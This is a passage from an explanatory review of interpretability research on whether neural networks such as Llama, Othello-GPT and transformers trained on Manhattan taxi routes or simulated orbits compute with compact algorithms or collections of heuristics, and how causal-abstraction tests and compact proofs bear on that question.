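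This suggests that the model compares numbers with numbers and units with units, but not that it combines the results crudely. The test's predictions came from adding the two differences at full precision, which always gives the right answer. Converting first and comparing first are both exact methods that differ only in the order they add the four terms of the margin. The evidence that the model's method is inexact therefore comes from the surrogate models, not the swaps.

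The researchers say that heuristic and exact computation "may coexist" within the same model, and that their tests rank explanations but don't identify the mechanism. A related model that reasons in writing does convert units explicitly. For example, it changed 4.597 cm to 45.97 mm before comparing it with 46.431 mm.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether transformers could learn the street map of Manhattan from taxi routes. Each route listed an origin, a destination and a series of compass directions, such as "N NE E". The transformers learned to predict the next direction without seeing a map. The real map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets connecting them.

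The researchers trained one network on the shortest routes, a second on the shortest routes after random changes to the street lengths, and a third on random walks. All three almost always predicted a legal turn. For new pairs of origins and destinations, the first network found the true shortest route 97% of the time.

But legal turns are weak evidence that a model has learned a map. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect Four that has 1,000 rows and continues until the board is full. A program that chooses columns at random without looking at the board makes a legal move more than 99% of the time, because columns are rarely full.

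They therefore introduced stricter tests. If two routes reach the same intersection and have the same destination, the network should allow the same continuations after both. The compression score measures how well it does this. The distinction score measures how many of the correct differences in continuations the network captures when routes end in different places. They also forced detours by replacing the network's choice with a random legal turn 75% of the time.

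| Training routes | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 0% |
| Shortest, with altered street lengths | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 74% |

For the network trained on the shortest routes, replacing 10% of turns cut the share of valid routes to 8%. A program that tracked its position on a map would handle these changes easily, so the network's ability to find short routes must have come from something much narrower.

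The random-walk network was more robust, but Vafa and colleagues argued that its map was incoherent too. They drew the map implied by thousands of its routes and found streets that pointed in impossible directions and passed over other streets. When they instead inserted random errors into correct routes, at the same rate as the network's own errors, the resulting map was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the network's errors weren't just occasional mistakes made with a good map.

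### A good map in the random-walk network

In September 2026, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas reached a different conclusion in *World Modeling in Transformers* after examining the internal state of the random-walk network. They could read the taxi's current position from that state with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. They could also predict from it which intersection each legal turn would lead to, with 89.2% accuracy.

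To test whether the network uses its encoded position, researchers changed that position to an intersection one turn away from the destination. For 94% of the intersections they could test, the network responded in more than half of trials by choosing the turn that would reach the destination from the new position. The network also has a circular code for the direction of the destination. Removing this code left more than 99% of moves legal but cut the share of distant destinations the network reached from 94% to 23%.

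Any correct navigator would need a stored map, which is a large lookup table, because no short formula generates Manhattan's streets. The network uses its map in a fairly general way. It keeps a running estimate of its position and combines the streets available there with the direction of the destination, so it doesn't need to have memorised the route.

Beckmann and colleagues attribute most of the failures to the network losing track of its position. The codes for thousands of intersections overlap. When a ride has already been long but is still far from its destination, which rarely happens in training, the signal for the true position weakens. The code for another intersection can then become stronger than the code for the true one, and the network outputs a turn that would be legal at that other intersection. This is often harmless, because intersections with the same legal turns have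 similar codes.

Strengthening the correct position raised the share of routes without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%. In a harder detour test, which forced the turns to which the network assigned the lowest probability, success rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. Losing track of its position therefore explains some of the network's detour failures, but many remained after the correction.

These findings also explain why the earlier tests suggested that the network had a bad map. The errors that Vafa and colleagues inserted for comparison were random, while the network's errors depend on how intersections overlap and are concentrated in difficult rides. The compression score also depends on more than whether the network encodes the same position for two routes. In 146 pairs of routes that Beckmann and colleagues checked, the network had the correct intersection both times, but 94 pairs failed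 the test because the continuations led into difficult rides.

By contrast, in the two networks trained on shortest routes, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read the position for only 12.7% and 17.1% of intersections, and they found little evidence that either network encoded how the streets connect. Route errors alone could not show that detours exposed a poor map in these networks but mainly a problem with tracking position in the random-walk network.

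Longer training also reduces the failures. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) trained networks on the random walks for six passes instead of one. An ordinary network then produced valid routes 85% of the time when random detours replaced 75% of its turns. A network also trained to predict its own next internal state did so 95% of the time. Some of the failures in the 2024 study may therefore have come from stopping training too early.

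### Planetary orbits and the law of gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested generalisation with new tasks. They reasoned that if a network predicts orbits by using Newton's laws, it should quickly learn other tasks that depend on the same laws.

They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. It predicted the positions in new solar systems almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999). They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force between a planet and its sun, which Newton's law gives as

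*F* ∝ *m*₁*m*₂/*r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses and *r* is the distance between them. For our own solar system, they supplied the correct force at 1% of the points, and the network's predictions for the rest were poor.

In a larger test, they trained the network on forces from thousands of solar systems. They then described its predictions using symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data. Five samples produced five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When they repeated the procedure with a simple predictor that received the true masses and positions, the search recovered Newton's law every time.

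Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it had learned "task-specific heuristics". The five formulas are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because they all describe the same trained network and each came from a random sample of points in the same test set. If the network's predictions were simply inaccurate, the search could easily return a different formula each time, even if the network had not learned five separate laws.

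A broader test supports the narrower claim that the network doesn't generalise from Newtonian quantities. The researchers made 100 small datasets in which the answer was a simple function of the planets' masses, relative positions and velocities, and trained a separate copy of the network on each. The copies often gave different answers for very similar states and similar answers for very different ones. For networks trained on Othello, the same method suggested a specific alternative, that they tend to treat boards with the same legal moves alike.

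Vafa and colleagues also gave three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the positions of a planet at 450 times and the strength of the force at 10 of them. Most of the models' estimates of the force at the other times were poor. But the prompt didn't say that the values were forces, so the models may have done poorly because they didn't recognise the problem, not because they couldn't apply Newton's law.

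### Ellipses instead of forces

A network can predict orbits with a compact rule that doesn't involve forces. Kepler did this before Newton by describing orbits as ellipses. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) found that transformers may do the same.

They first found a problem with how the original network represented space. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and made each interval a separate token. The tokens started with unrelated vectors, so the network had to learn which positions were close together. Even after training, a linear readout recovered the coordinates only roughly (R² of about 0.86), and this imprecision makes it hard to calculate a force that depends on distance.

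Liu and colleagues therefore trained new networks on exact coordinates, with some noise added so that small errors would not build up. They varied how many past positions the networks could see, then used linear probes to look for the shape of the ellipse and the force:

| Visible positions | Ellipse (R²) | Force (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | 0.999 |

Two positions are enough for a Newtonian prediction. If **x** is the planet's position, **a** its acceleration due to gravity and Δ*t* a short time step, then

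**x**(next) ≈ 2**x**(now) − **x**(previous) + **a**(Δ*t*)²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the sun. With 100 positions, a network can instead fit an ellipse and continue along it. These networks also made more accurate predictions, so training on orbits alone does little to make a network with a long context learn about forces.

Probes can't establish that the networks used either quantity, and they could read both fairly easily in every case. The task was also simpler than the original one, because the strength of the sun's gravity was always the same and a planet's acceleration therefore depended only on its position. The earlier network had to handle suns of different masses.

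Still, the results suggest another explanation for the 2025 findings. A network's failure to learn Newton's law on a new task is good evidence that it doesn't predict orbits by calculating forces. But a network that fits ellipses would probably fail too, and its method would be a compact algorithm rather than a bag of heuristics. Since Liu and colleagues found ellipse fitting in networks they trained themselves, it remains unclear which method the original network used.

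## When a collection of rules counts as an algorithm

The disagreement over how Llama adds depends partly on what counts as an algorithm. The usual proposed criteria for distinguishing an algorithm from a bag of heuristics are ordered steps, generality, exactness and a short description.

### Order, generality and exactness

An algorithm's steps don't all need a fixed order, though people often picture an algorithm as a recipe. Counting votes is a valid procedure even though the ballots can be counted in any order. Similarly, a network adds up the contributions of its heuristics, and their order doesn't affect the total. Every network also has some order, since each layer works on what earlier layers produced.

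In 1979, the computer scientist Robert Kowalski proposed the equation "Algorithm = Logic + Control". The logic determines which answers are right, and the control is the strategy for reaching them. Programmers can change the control to make a program faster without changing what it computes. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms et al., 2026) applies the same idea to neural networks, holding a network's function fixed and looking for the division into parts that people can understand most easily. On Kowalski's view, a bare list of heuristics is incomplete because it doesn't specify how the rules combine. The control need not put the rules in a sequence, and could simply add up the logits and choose the highest.

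Generality doesn't separate algorithms from collections of rules well. A lookup table can handle every input in its range, and a procedure for finding the next weekday can be an algorithm even though it handles only seven inputs. Column addition works for numbers of any length, and a network with a fixed number of layers may not be able to do that in one pass. The adding circuit in a 32-bit processor also can't add longer numbers in one pass, yet engineers still say that it implements an algorithm.

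Exactness doesn't distinguish algorithms from collections of heuristics either. Newton's method for square roots is a well-known algorithm even though it produces approximations, and a table of correct sums is exact but isn't a compact algorithm. The noisy carries in Qwen3-4B could come from one general procedure that the network executes imprecisely. A short description is a better criterion than any of these, but it must be applied carefully.

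### One line or a hundred entries

The last digit of a sum depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, *x* and *y*. A model could therefore store a hundred rules of the form "ends in *x* plus ends in *y* gives ends in *z*". All hundred follow from one line,

*z* = (*x* + *y*) mod 10

where "mod 10" means the remainder after division by 10. In the programming language Python this takes eight characters, or 64 bits.

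Now suppose that someone fills the same hundred entries with random digits, so that 6 and 9 might give 2. There are 10¹⁰⁰ such tables, and picking out one of them takes

100 × log₂ 10 ≈ 332 bits.

A few of these tables have shorter descriptions, but almost none can be described in 64 bits or fewer, because there are far fewer descriptions that short than there are tables. The gap between table and formula widens quickly with size. For the last three digits of a sum, an arbitrary table would need about 10 million bits, while the formula needs only two more characters.

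A short rule generates the addition table but not a random one, yet the same neurons could store either. Suppose each of a hundred neurons responds to one pair of last digits, like the lookup features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and promotes one final digit. Changing only the digits they promote would turn the addition table into a random one, without changing the number of neurons or how they detect their inputs. Ablations would look alike too, since switching off the neuron for 6 and 9 would spoil only the problems with those endings in both cases.

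There are also cases in between. If the neuron for 6 and 9 wrongly promoted 4, we could describe the table with the formula and one correction. Each correction takes roughly 10 bits, with about 6.6 to specify which of the hundred entries is wrong and about 3.2 to specify which of the nine wrong digits it contains. After about 27 corrections, the description would be as long as the full table.

This way of comparing descriptions is called minimum description length. The best description is the one whose rule and corrections have the smallest total length. Gauderis and colleagues use a version of it to rank explanations of networks, preferring the shortest one that is accurate to within a chosen tolerance. They acknowledge that the length of an explanation depends on who is reading it. For example, an explanation for someone who doesn't know what "mod" means would take more than eight characters.

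Any network that always gets the last digit of a sum right outputs (*x* + *y*) mod 10, whether it stores a hundred pairs or rotates a point around a circle. A short description of its outputs therefore isn't enough to show that it uses a compact algorithm. For this reason, Gauderis and colleagues distinguish explanations that match only a network's outputs from those that also match its internal steps. For the network that stores pairs, an explanation that matches the internal steps would be "one neuron for each pair, promoting (*x* + *y*) mod 10".

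That is also short, so by this standard an error-free table of last digits is nearly a compact algorithm. Excluding it requires a further condition, such as having parts that the network reuses across entries. A circular code has such parts, because the same rotation handles every pair. In the lookup network, each entry is separate, so training could get one wrong and the other 99 right.

### An adder made of local tests

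The parallel adder is a standard example in circuit theory of an algorithm that looks like a collection of small rules. Column addition passes the carry along one column at a time, so longer numbers take longer, while a parallel adder works out all the carries at once. Like the small networks trained on long sums, it distinguishes columns that generate a carry (totals of 10 or more) from columns that pass one on (totals of 9). A carry enters a column if some lower column generates one and every column between them passes it on.

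If we number the columns from 0 at the right, the carry into column 3, the thousands, is

*c*₃ = *g*₂ or (*g*₁ and *p*₂) or (*g*₀ and *p*₁ and *p*₂)

where *g* means that a column generates a carry and *p* that it passes one on. In 3,467 + 2,538, the units add up to 15, so they generate a carry. The tens and the hundreds both add up to 9, so they pass it on. The last of the three tests succeeds, the thousands digit is 3 + 2 + 1 = 6, and the sum is 6,005.

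Processors use binary versions of this method, and Charles Babbage designed a mechanism for anticipating carries in the 19th century. Adding two ten-digit numbers takes 55 tests like the three above. The tests can all run at once, and if each test can take any number of inputs, the number of stages doesn't grow with the length of the numbers. This would suit a transformer, which has many units per layer but a fixed number of layers.

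All 55 tests follow from a rule that can be stated in one sentence, but someone who examined them one by one might well describe them as 55 heuristics. Disabling the test that succeeded for 3,467 + 2,538, for example, would affect only about one random sum in 220, since the units generate a carry 45% of the time and the tens and hundreds each pass one on 10% of the time. That test would therefore look like a specialised rule for a rare case.

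Local rules in Othello-GPT are compatible with a compact algorithm, for a reason from circuit theory that came up in the discussion of the Othello report. A program that checks for legal moves would loop over the squares of the board, but a network that ran all the checks at once would have no loop, only many local tests. To show that Othello-GPT has a compact algorithm, somebody would still need to find the short rule that generates its neurons.

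### One program for every length

A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so an adder for three-digit numbers can't add four-digit ones. Circuit theorists therefore study families of circuits, with one circuit for each input length. Unless we add a further condition, the circuits in a family can be completely unrelated, and the family can even solve problems that no program can solve. No program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. But we could number all programs and define circuit *n* to output the correct answer for program *n*. Each circuit is trivial because it always outputs the same yes or no, but no program can produce them all.

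To rule this out, theorists define uniform families, in which a single program takes the input length and produces the circuit for that length. Stricter versions also limit the time or memory the program may use. The parallel adder belongs to a uniform family because a short program that loops over the columns can write out the tests for numbers of any length.

This test can't be applied to a single trained network, because any one circuit, however messy, belongs to some uniform family whose program can contain a copy of it. Researchers can instead train networks for several sizes of a problem and check whether one description fits them all. The small adders come closest to this, since the same carrying procedure fitted networks trained on numbers of different lengths. Similarly, McCracken and colleagues related networks of different sizes by one formula, finding that the number of frequencies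 grows with the logarithm of the modulus.

Researchers could test a pretrained language model on a wider range of numbers and see how much their description of how it adds has to grow. For three-digit sums instead of two-digit ones, an account based on circular codes might need a few additional, longer periods, while one based on ranges and digit patterns would probably need many more rules.

We could also call a network compact if a short program produces its weights, but the script that trained it would then qualify. With the same random numbers and hardware, that script should produce the same weights. Othello-GPT learned from randomly generated games, so even its training data has a short description. By this measure, every network trained on computer-generated examples is compact, however messy its workings. The script doesn't help us understand the network, because using it means repeating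 the whole training. A useful measure of compactness therefore has to include both the length of a description and how much work it saves.

### Measuring compactness with proofs

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose a measure of this kind. If researchers understand how a network works, they should be able to prove that it is accurate without running it on every input. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that a complete record of a network's calculation on an input proves what the output is, but explains it poorly because the record is neither concise nor illuminating. A compact proof should be much shorter than those records for all the inputs combined.

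Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, each with a single attention head and no MLP, to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of the roughly 16.8 million possible inputs. The head gave any number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, and copied what it attended to. If two numbers were ten apart, the larger would get more than 200,000 times as much attention.

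The researchers turned this explanation into 102 ways of proving that a network is accurate. Each is a calculation on the network's weights that yields a guaranteed minimum accuracy. Wherever the explanation leaves something open, the proof assumes the worst. These are averages for three of the strategies:

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Values left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% | 1 billion |
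| Analyse the network's pathways separately | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Also use the pattern in the attention | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |

The 34-million-operation proof only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers, because the researchers showed that a network that gets these right also gets the rest right. Of the three proofs, the one that needs the fewest operations goes further by treating all clearly smaller numbers as a group. The last column counts the values that someone would still have to look up even if the explanation were correct, like the corrections to the table of last digits.

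Shorter proofs generally required more understanding of the network. Proofs of similar length tended to give stronger guarantees for networks that fitted the explanation more closely. These results support using proofs to evaluate explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends them for assessing an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together, whichever method produced it.

But a guarantee of 70% is weak for networks that are almost always right. Gross and colleagues attribute much of the problem to small leftover terms that look like noise. These do little harm in practice, but a proof has to allow for the worst possible combination of them unless a known reason rules it out. In one version, this worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless. The researchers suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such noise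 doesn't build up. A weak guarantee is therefore poor evidence for a bag of heuristics, since these networks get one even though their algorithm, "attend to the largest number and copy it", is about as compact as an algorithm can be.

Yip and colleagues extended the method to the MLP of the Pizza networks. Earlier researchers had checked what this layer does by trying every input, which compresses nothing. Treating each neuron as a thin rectangle under a curve gives a formula that can be used to bound the layer's error without trying every input. In the main network, the actual error was 3% to 5%, depending on the frequency, while the proof guaranteed only upper bounds of 48% to 70%. Any bound below 100% still means that the formula explains some of what the layer does.

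They also checked how often the formula applies across 151 networks trained from different starting points. In 100 of them, every neuron had the same main frequency at its input and output, as the formula requires. Another 27 each had fewer than ten exceptions among their 512 neurons.

Exceptions to a rule can turn out to follow a rule of their own. In the main network, the Pizza formula explained only 86% of the variance in the logits. Yip and colleagues traced the rest to a weaker second wave in each neuron, almost always at twice the neuron's main frequency. This wave supports the correct answer when the two numbers lie opposite each other on the circle, where the Pizza method is weakest. The amount of variance left unexplained therefore depends partly on how far the research has progressed.

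Gross and colleagues had to write their proofs by hand for one simple task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to build such proofs automatically from a crosscoder, a set of learned features that reconstructs several layers of a network. The researchers tried this on a 33-million-parameter language model that writes simple stories, and obtained meaningful guarantees for a single MLP layer but not for the whole model.

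A major source of error was that many features affect the same neuron. At a typical neuron, the strongest feature accounted for only about 30% of the total input from features. Keeping only that feature at each neuron of one layer preserved 10% of the performance achieved with all the features. Training the features to overlap less raised this to 63%. An account of arithmetic that depends on many overlapping contributions will be hard to turn into a compact proof for the same reason. The method is not yet practical for large models, so it can't settle the disagreement about Llama.

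### How the cases compare

Without such proofs, we can still ask which of the networks have a known short rule that generates their parts, and what that rule leaves out:

| Case | Short generating rule | Left over |
|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | One formula, repeated for each frequency | Neurons that don't fit, in about a third of Yip and colleagues' networks |
| Small adders for long numbers | The same labels and carry rule for every column | Rare errors |
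| Llama 3.1 8B, addition | Partial: remainders for six periods | How the neurons combine the two numbers |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, addition | (*x* + *y*) mod 10 for last digits | How it estimates the size of the sum |
| Llama 3 8B, four operations | None known, only five types of rule | 9% of neurons unlabelled, and loose labels for the rest |
| Othello-GPT | The game's rules for legal-move patterns, none known for captures | Rules that misfire, neurons that track the move count |
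| Manhattan, random walks | A general way of choosing turns | The street map |

The small networks trained on a single task have the clearest rules, perhaps partly because researchers can study them exhaustively. For the larger models, "none known" may mean that no short rule exists or that nobody has found one yet.

A long description of how a model does a task is evidence for heuristics only if a much shorter solution to the same task exists, as one does for addition. Any correct navigator of Manhattan needs a large stored map, so a long description of a model that navigates Manhattan is not evidence that it uses heuristics.

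The rules of Othello generate the list of legal-move patterns, but nobody has found a formula for how Othello-GPT divides these patterns among its neurons.

### The heuristics hypothesis

*(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is*, a post by the pseudonymous Sodium (October 2024), proposes that heuristics are a good way to describe neural networks in general. It defines a heuristic as a "local, interpretable, and simple function" that a network learns from its training data. Each layer contains many heuristics, and later layers use their outputs. A network generalises by combining heuristics in ways it didn't encounter in training. The post also suggests, with less confidence, that learning and combining enough heuristics could be sufficient for human-level AI and beyond.

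This definition is broader than the one that fits the arithmetic studies. It includes exact logical operations, so each test in a parallel adder would qualify. The hypothesis also allows a network to plan or search, as long as heuristics carry out the steps. The hypothesis is therefore compatible with a compact algorithm.

Sodium points out that almost any computation can be split into heuristics if their number is unlimited. In the extreme case, one rule for each possible input would reproduce any network, and no experiment could refute a hypothesis that allows this. For Sodium, the important claim is instead that people will be able to understand the resulting heuristics, of which there may be a thousand to a million per forward pass.

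One commenter replied that this doesn't follow from the definition, since a computer is hard to understand even though it is built from simple logic gates. The commenter suggested adding limits, such as requiring each heuristic to depend on fewer than five others. Sodium agreed that limits would make the hypothesis stronger, but wanted more experimental evidence before choosing any.

Description length is one such limit, because a bag of heuristics explains little if it takes as much space as a list of the answers. An arbitrary table of answers to the 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 would need about 76,000 bits. Kantamneni and Tegmark's description of GPT-J's neurons has about 124,000 adjustable values, so it would exceed this limit even at one bit per value. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since their description covers the inputs of thousands of neurons as well as the answers.

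Sodium also warns of a "streetlight effect", in which researchers collect more evidence for simple rules because these are easier to find than complex structures, regardless of what networks actually do. The study of Llama 3 8B is open to this objection because it used predefined labels.

The same bias can favour algorithms that researchers already know. They found circular codes with tools designed to detect waves, and at first missed the order in modular multiplication. An unfamiliar algorithm would be the hardest to find, since its parts would look like unrelated rules until someone worked out what generated them. Mathematicians have proved that no program can find the shortest description of every list. A shorter description might still turn up, so the claim that a network uses only a bag of heuristics is always provisional.

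## Whether experiments can single out one algorithm

Nikankin and colleagues studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B and intervened on the models' internal states. Kantamneni and Tegmark did the same but reported a different mechanism. Neither team necessarily made a mistake, because they worked in opposite directions. Nikankin and colleagues found the neurons that mattered and then labelled them, while Kantamneni and Tegmark started from a circular procedure and looked for places where the models might carry it out. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, call these strategies "where-then-what" and "what-then-where". With either strategy, a successful test shows that an account fits the network, but other accounts might also fit.

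### What it takes for an algorithm to fit

The usual standard for a fit is causal abstraction. An algorithm describes a network in this sense if changing one of the algorithm's variables always has the same effect as making the matching change inside the network. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give a formal condition that amounts to

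translate(run(network with a change)) = run(algorithm with the matching change)

where the translation says which internal states stand for which values of the algorithm's variables. Interchange interventions, which copy a value from one run into another, are the standard way to test this.

In the earlier example of adding three numbers, the algorithm has one intermediate variable, *s* = *x* + *y*, and outputs *s* + *z*. Suppose one unit in a network's middle layer holds *x* + *y* and another holds *z*. Copying the first unit's value from a run on 4, 5, 7 into a run on 1, 2, 3 gives 9 + 3 = 12, as the algorithm predicts. An algorithm that starts with *t* = *y* + *z* instead doesn't fit this layer, because *y* + *z* can't be computed from *x* + *y* and *z* alone.

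Now suppose the layer holds *x*, *y* and *z* in three separate units, and the next layer adds them at once. A researcher can describe the same layer with the coordinates *x* + *y*, *x* − *y* and *z*. Copying only *x* + *y* from the first run into the second gives 12, so the first algorithm fits. If the researcher instead uses the coordinates *y* + *z*, *y* − *z* and *x*, copying only *y* + *z* gives 1 + 12 = 13, so the rival fits as well. Both algorithms get perfect scores, although the layer hasn't added anything yet. Apart from their scale, these changes of coordinates are rotations, the kind of translation that distributed alignment search learns.

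### Forty-five thousand readings of one small network

Méloux and colleagues counted how many explanations can fit a single network. They trained a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output to compute exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. There are several ways to compute XOR, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A".

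The network was small enough for the researchers to try every possible circuit, and 85 circuits got every answer right on their own. The researchers then listed every way to read the neurons in each circuit as logic gates. They could often divide a neuron's activations into 0s and 1s in more than one way. Each division makes the neuron a different gate and adds choices in the next layer, so the number of readings multiplies. They found an average of about 536 readings per circuit, or roughly 45,500 in total.

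They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and using interchange interventions to look for the algorithms' variables in every set of neurons. Both algorithms fitted the network perfectly, and there were 159 ways to place them in it.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements rose from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced both numbers, up to about four gates.

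These totals count the same algorithm in two places as two accounts, so they are much larger than the number of different algorithms. XOR also has only four possible inputs, so a wrong account has few chances to fail. The 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 are a stricter test, although a language model has far more places where an account might fit by chance. Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, but that task still has only two possible answers.

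Different circuits can also carry out the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied how five Pythia models copy a repeated sequence, such as predicting D after "A B C D … A B C". They extracted 75 circuits using groups of tokens that varied in how common they were in the training text. The circuits had different connections, even when the researchers repeated the search with equally common tokens. But connections found with one group of tokens generally also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared across most groups were enough to achieve at least 99% of the circuits' performance. As a check, the researchers trained small transformers to follow two different rules, and their method told them apart.

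Other studies are less reassuring. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that reasonable changes to the analysis produced different circuits that were not interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in pretrained language models. Alternative circuits were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. The study also reached opposite conclusions about the same neurons when it set them to zero and when it replaced their activations with values from other inputs. This is a concern for the Llama 3 8B study, whose main evidence that the heuristic neurons matter comes from setting them to zero.

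### Matching any algorithm to any network

Distributed alignment search allows only rotations as translations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if researchers may use any translation that they can reverse. They proved that every algorithm for a task then fits every network that performs the task, provided that

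- the possible inputs can be listed one after another, as texts can;
- different inputs always lead to different internal states;
- every layer has some state that leads to each possible answer;
- the network has enough layers and units to give each of the algorithm's variables a place, with at least one unit left over in each layer.

The proof depends on there being more real numbers than inputs, which lets the translation store the whole input in every coordinate. In the example with three numbers, it could turn the state for 1, 2, 3 into the pair (0.123, 0.123) and the state for 4, 5, 7 into (0.457, 0.457). Replacing the first coordinate of the first pair with that of the second gives (0.457, 0.123), a pair that no input produces. The translation can therefore match this pair with any unused internal state, including one that makes the network output 12, as the first algorithm predicts.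 To make the rival algorithm fit, it would instead match the pair with a state that leads to 13. Infinitely many states lead to each answer, so there are always unused ones available.

Such a translation is in effect a lookup table that lists the right result for every swap. The translation itself carries out the algorithm, so a perfect score provides almost no evidence about the network.

The theorem shows that these translations exist, but it doesn't show that researchers would find one by accident. To test this, Sutter and colleagues trained flexible neural networks as translations for Pythia models. The models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the other person's name. The proposed algorithm had one intermediate variable, the order in which the names appear. The results of swaps matched the algorithm's predictions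 100% of the time, even in untrained models with random weights.

Rotations were less prone to false matches. In the 410-million-parameter model, they came close to a perfect match only after full training, and the match improved roughly as the model got better at the task. The flexible translations also failed on test sentences containing names that weren't in their training data.

### Simple translations can mislead too

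One reply is therefore to allow only simple translations, partly because later parts of the network can probably use information easily if a simple readout can recover it. The restriction doesn't exclude circular codes, since a rotation can isolate the two coordinates that contain a circle. Geiger and colleagues know of no pretrained large language model in which a causal variable requires a nonlinear translation, though they cite nonlinear representations in small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols.

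However, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) showed in *Parasite Features* that linear translations can also find variables that a model doesn't use. They invented a rule that sentences about a man take a singular verb and sentences about a woman take a plural one. The language model Pythia-1B doesn't follow this rule, but they found a linear translation under which swaps changed its output as if it did. The translation combined a direction that separates men from women with an unrelated direction that makes plural verbs more likely. Copying the combined value from a sentence about a woman into one about a man moved the model's state along both directions, so the verb became plural.

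The same study found a similar variable for carrying in Llama 3.1 8B. If Llama used column addition, copying the carry value from 18 + 11, which has no carry, into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations alone couldn't reliably produce this result, but a rotation followed by a linear adjustment of just two coordinates could. This might have looked like proof that Llama carries.

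But when the researchers removed those two coordinates at layer 20, accuracy on two-digit sums fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. The direction that separated sums with a carry from sums without one was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer by ten. The corresponding directions were not at right angles for a variable that a model does use, whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. The researchers could even link the carry direction to changes in the answer by amounts other than ten.

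This case is less clear than the verb case, because a carry should add ten, and other parts of Llama may have compensated for the missing coordinates. But Feucht and colleagues located Llama's addition in layer 18, so we wouldn't expect the addition to need a carry at layer 20. Their account does better on the same check, since accuracy on addition fell sharply when they set the 28 neurons in their account to zero. An intervention that produces the predicted answer is much more convincing when removing the same component also impairs performance.

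### Prediction and simplicity

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem about unrestricted translations but still defend causal abstraction. They compare the theorem to an older objection by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who argued that on a loose enough definition, physical systems carry out computations trivially. In response, they distinguish implementing an algorithm from being explained by it. A network implements all of these algorithms in a minimal sense, because each translation correctly matches internal changes to their results. They doubt that anyone could ask for more when both the network and the behaviour are fixed. But researchers nearly always want to know what a network will do with new inputs or after further training, and most of these translations don't help predict that.

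They illustrate this with a task used to study abstract thought in children and animals. Someone sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. One circuit checks each pair and compares the results. Another checks the first pair and computes the final answer directly from all four objects. The second circuit can be translated into the first, because the result for the first pair and the final answer together determine whether the second pair matches. But it would be odd to explain the second circuit's success by saying it checks the second pair. A child who does check each pair should also succeed when one pair consists of arrows, as long as the child can tell whether arrows match.

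Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) found some evidence that internal variables help with prediction. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, they predicted whether language models would answer correctly on unfamiliar kinds of input, and such variables worked better than internal features chosen without regard to their causal role. In arithmetic, the swaps between sums and questions about months are a test of this kind, because a translation that only happened to fit plain sums would be unlikely to make Llama answer "February".

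Preferring the shortest description also helps if its length includes the translation, because a translation that lists a result for every possible swap would be far too long. But the false carry variable would still pass, because specifying it takes only a few directions. Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the shortest description couldn't single out one account of their networks, and they question whether one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different algorithm.

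Another option is to assume more about the network. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) proves that a known procedure recovers a causal abstraction in systems with a low-rank structure. This roughly means that a few underlying factors account for the connections among many variables. The result can help with language models only to the extent that they have this structure.

### A bag of heuristics faces the same test

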